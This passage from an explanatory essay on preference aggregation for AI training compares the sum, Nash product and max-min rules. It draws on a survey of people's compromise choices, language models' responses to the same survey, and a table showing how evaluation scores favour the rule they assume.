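The adaptive method gives more weight to groups with low past scores. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The method had the best scores in every row, but no policy can have a higher average than one that truly maximizes the average. The models trained on the average must therefore have fallen short of the maximum, at least on the test questions. So the gaps between columns reflect how well training worked as well as which rule the developer chose.

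These rewards also share a scale, because each is defined as the match between a prediction and a group's answers. The experiments therefore avoid the problem of comparing rewards learned from separate groups' choices. Neither study trained a model on the Nash product.

### What people choose as a compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* asked American adults to choose between proposals for a local health department. Each proposal gave each of three equal-sized groups a different benefit, such as a cheaper medical visit or a shorter wait. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both.

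In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. When the rules disagreed, 67% to 76% of responses in the three chart conditions favoured the Nash proposal, and 11% to 18% favoured the utilitarian one. Without charts, 54% favoured the Nash proposal and 17% the utilitarian one. Random choice would have given each proposal 33%. The Nash proposal led even when participants saw only the chart designed to display the sum.

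However, these scenarios test a narrow contrast. With three equal groups and only those three numbers, the two rules strictly disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and the other gives every group 51. The sum favours the first by 203 to 153, and the product favours the second by 132,651 to 10,201. But max-min also favours the second, as would anyone who simply likes equal shares. The paper reports that participants also preferred the Nash product in a further set of scenarios with random numbers, and in cases where it disagreed with max-min or with a sum that penalized inequality. It also cites earlier experiments in which people preferred maximizing the total to maximizing the minimum. These results suggest that many people want to avoid leaving a group with almost nothing, but will accept some inequality for a large enough gain.

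Participants also had trouble with the numbers when they saw them without charts. When both rules recommended the same proposal, participants picked it in only 42% of responses without charts, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

The survey is evidence against treating the sum as the obvious or neutral choice, but it cannot show which rule is right. Its wording, "best compromise", encourages people to look for a middle way, and a majority can share a mistaken moral intuition. Participants judged benefits to imaginary groups, rather than choosing how a model should treat the participants themselves. They also had all the information that comparisons leave out, including a common unit and a clear zero. Because the groups were equal in size, their answers don't show whether a quarter of the annotators should count for a quarter of the total.

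The researchers asked language models the same questions, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash proposal even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, GPT-4's choices in the main set were better than chance only if the prompt described the Nash calculation. Smaller models' choices were closer to random.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that language models allocating resources tended the opposite way, towards utilitarian allocations, often with severe inequality. Social persuasion could easily change their decisions. If a developer asked a language model to choose the welfare function, the answer might depend mostly on how the question was worded.

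### Scores that already assume a rule

A developer needs a score to say which trained model is better, and most scores already combine the types in some way. The table compares three policies from the running example, with almost no KL penalty. The sum and the Nash rule use size weights, as do the averages and the geometric mean. The last two columns show how often annotators would prefer the policy's answer to one from a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often.

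| Policy chosen by | Average value | Geometric mean | Lowest value | Average win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 58% | 28% |
| Nash product | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 55% | 49% |
| Max-min | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 53% | 53% |

Each rule scores highest on the measure it maximises, so a paper that reports only the average win rate will tend to favour the sum, and one that reports only the worst group's win rate will tend to favour max-min. Win rates also impose their own scale, which has the weaknesses of log-odds described earlier.

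More elaborate scores have the same problem. The distortion that Brodkey and colleagues report for the worst-served group treats equal proportional losses as equally bad, then applies a worst-group rule. Cobben and colleagues report only utilitarian accuracy in their main results because their three welfare functions usually agree. Reporting only that score leaves out little information about their games, but would leave out a great deal in the table above.

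Publishing each type's results separately, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for MaxMin-RLHF, lets readers apply their own weights. Researchers can also score every policy under every rule, which is how Bakker and colleagues found their unexpected result. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) makes this comparison outside language models, for policies that affect a whole population. In its data, the policy with the highest average welfare left the worst-affected quarter of people 14.6% worse off than the policy designed for them. Choosing the policy designed for that quarter lowered average welfare by 5.4%.
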